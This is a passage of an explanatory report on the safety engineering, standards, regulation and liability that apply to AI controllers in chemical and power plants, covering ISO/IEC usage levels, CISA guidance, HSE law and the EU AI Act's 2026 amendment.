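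Limiting the AI's actions can make a proof much simpler, because engineers may not need to analyse the AI at all. Suppose liquid can never accumulate in a tank faster than 40 m³ an hour, and a separate trip closes the inlet within one minute once only 1 m³ of free space remains. During that minute the tank gains at most

40 / 60 ≈ 0.67 m³

so it cannot overflow, whatever the AI orders. This holds for a good controller, a faulty one or one under an attacker's control, provided that the sensor and valve work and the flow limit is right. Someone has to keep checking those conditions. At Buncefield, the flow into the tank rose by more than 60% shortly before the explosion.

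A company can also run the AI alongside its operators, recording what the AI would do but not letting it act. This is safe and tests the AI on real upsets, but those are rare. To show that the AI fails in fewer than 10% of upsets, a company would need 29 successes in a row. That would take almost 15 years at a plant with two serious upsets a year, or about a year and a half across ten similar plants.

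Parallel running tests an AI's first response better than its later ones. Once the operator acts, the plant responds to that action, so nobody sees where the AI's second or third action would have led. The later actions matter because all three trips in Alhazmi's tests followed a series of actions that each passed the checks. Engineers could test them by replaying the recorded upsets in a simulator, subject to the simulator's usual limitations.

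Records matter in all these methods. Vyas and colleagues consider it non-negotiable for industrial use to log each proposal, the information behind it, the validator's verdict and the outcome. They would also judge an updated model by the validator's verdicts on recorded faults, not by how closely its wording matches that of the old answers.

### Safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. According to ISO/IEC, the field's mature standards do not address AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report describes the risks and the available methods but sets no requirements for products to meet.

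Its main contribution is a way to classify AI by how close it is to a safety function. The last column gives illustrative examples for a process plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to trip a reactor |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Software that diagnoses a sticking trip valve |
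| B1 and B2 | Helps people to develop the safety system (B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | A tool that drafts the logic for a trip |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the plant trips |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two | A program that receives data through a one-way link to forecast energy bills |

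The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili would probably be at level C. Cutting their connection to the safety system would not move them to level D, because they could still drive the plant towards a trip.

ISO/IEC also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I under existing standards. Class II requires additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for Class III. A model based on well-understood physics is easier to justify than one based only on patterns in data. Existing standards rely on engineers writing down what a program must do and then checking the program against that specification. But a machine-learning model gets much of its behaviour from examples, and ISO/IEC warns that training on common cases can lead it to overlook rare but critical ones.

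The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this material into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as covering AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. Companies are to use it with the existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that gaps in the current standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI.

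ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, is unfinished. The voting and comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can change considerably, so a company that designs a system around one may have to revise the system later.

### Guidance and law in the United States and Britain

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises companies to keep a person in the loop. It also advises them to check first whether established technology would do the job. If a company does choose AI, it should decide in advance how poor the system's performance may become before the plant returns to conventional control, and it should know how many false alarms to expect for each real fault.

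Under the guidance, contracts should also give the company control over when AI features are on or off, and vendors should tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The guidance is voluntary, and BP and several technology companies contributed to it.

Binding rules for American chemical plants apply to AI without mentioning it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard requires companies that handle listed hazardous chemicals to review the safety effects of a change in technology before making it. Installing an AI controller would normally be such a change.

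The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the commission described a scale from AI that informs people's decisions to AI that decides without them, and suggested that more autonomous systems might need closer scrutiny. The plan set out preparations for the use of AI but did not approve it for reactor control.

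Britain relies mainly on general safety law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so HSE considers that the Act already applies to AI. A company must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. This approach can cover new technology without new legislation, but companies must work out for themselves how much evidence is enough.

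HSE plans to publish new guidance on this in 2026/27. It has also examined AI in process safety at major-hazard sites, with support from the AI Security Institute. It is studying how relying on AI for mental work affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

### Which plants the EU's AI Act covers

The EU has gone further and written specific duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, amended the AI Act and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

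Annex III's critical infrastructure category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list chemical plants or refineries. Even at a power station, AI must meet two more conditions to count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's briefing. The AI must be a safety component that directly protects the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be officially designated a "critical entity", so the same software could be high-risk at one power station and not at another.

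The line between a safety component and a helpful tool is not clear. The high-risk systems listed in *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission page from the AI Act Service Desk, include one that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about functions such as shutdown procedures. The systems it lists as not high-risk include one that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. A tool that predicts alarms in a power station could resemble either. Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems work independently.

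A chemical plant is more likely to come under the Act through its equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if a third party has to assess the product. Examples include AI that triggers a shutdown based on gas concentrations or a predicted runaway pressure rise. AI that a vendor supplies later, as an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify.

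Controllers that only save energy are harder to classify. Under the Commission's draft, AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. By the same reasoning, an AI controller that saves steam might qualify if its failure could burst a vessel. But the draft predates the July amendment, which clarified the definition of a safety component. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a third law firm's summary, emphasises components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks, so companies should check the draft's examples against the amended text.

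The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the EU's machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

The postponement leaves many existing systems outside the Act. McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act will not apply to Annex III systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore install an AI system in 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties, but general safety law would still apply.

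### Who answers for an AI system's action

Courts cannot fine an AI system, so people and companies are held responsible. In Great Britain, according to HSE, the person or organisation that creates a risk is legally responsible for controlling it. At a plant this is usually the company, which cannot transfer that duty to a vendor by contract.

Vendors may also be responsible. After the Buncefield explosion, an English court fined five companies in 2010, including the firms that had supplied and installed the high-level switch. A vendor that supplied a defective AI controller, or failed to explain how to use it safely, could face a similar case.

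The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a person injured by a defective AI controller could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The company running the plant could not use the directive to recover lost production, so its claim would depend mainly on its contract with the vendor.

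Blame may also fall on the operator, especially if the system needed an operator's approval before it could act. An operator who has ten minutes and reliable readings can check a proposed action much better than one who has ten seconds during an alarm flood. CISA and its partners advise companies to define responsibilities in advance and to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any person's. Otherwise investigators might find a setpoint change logged under an operator's name and be unable to tell whether the operator or the AI made it.
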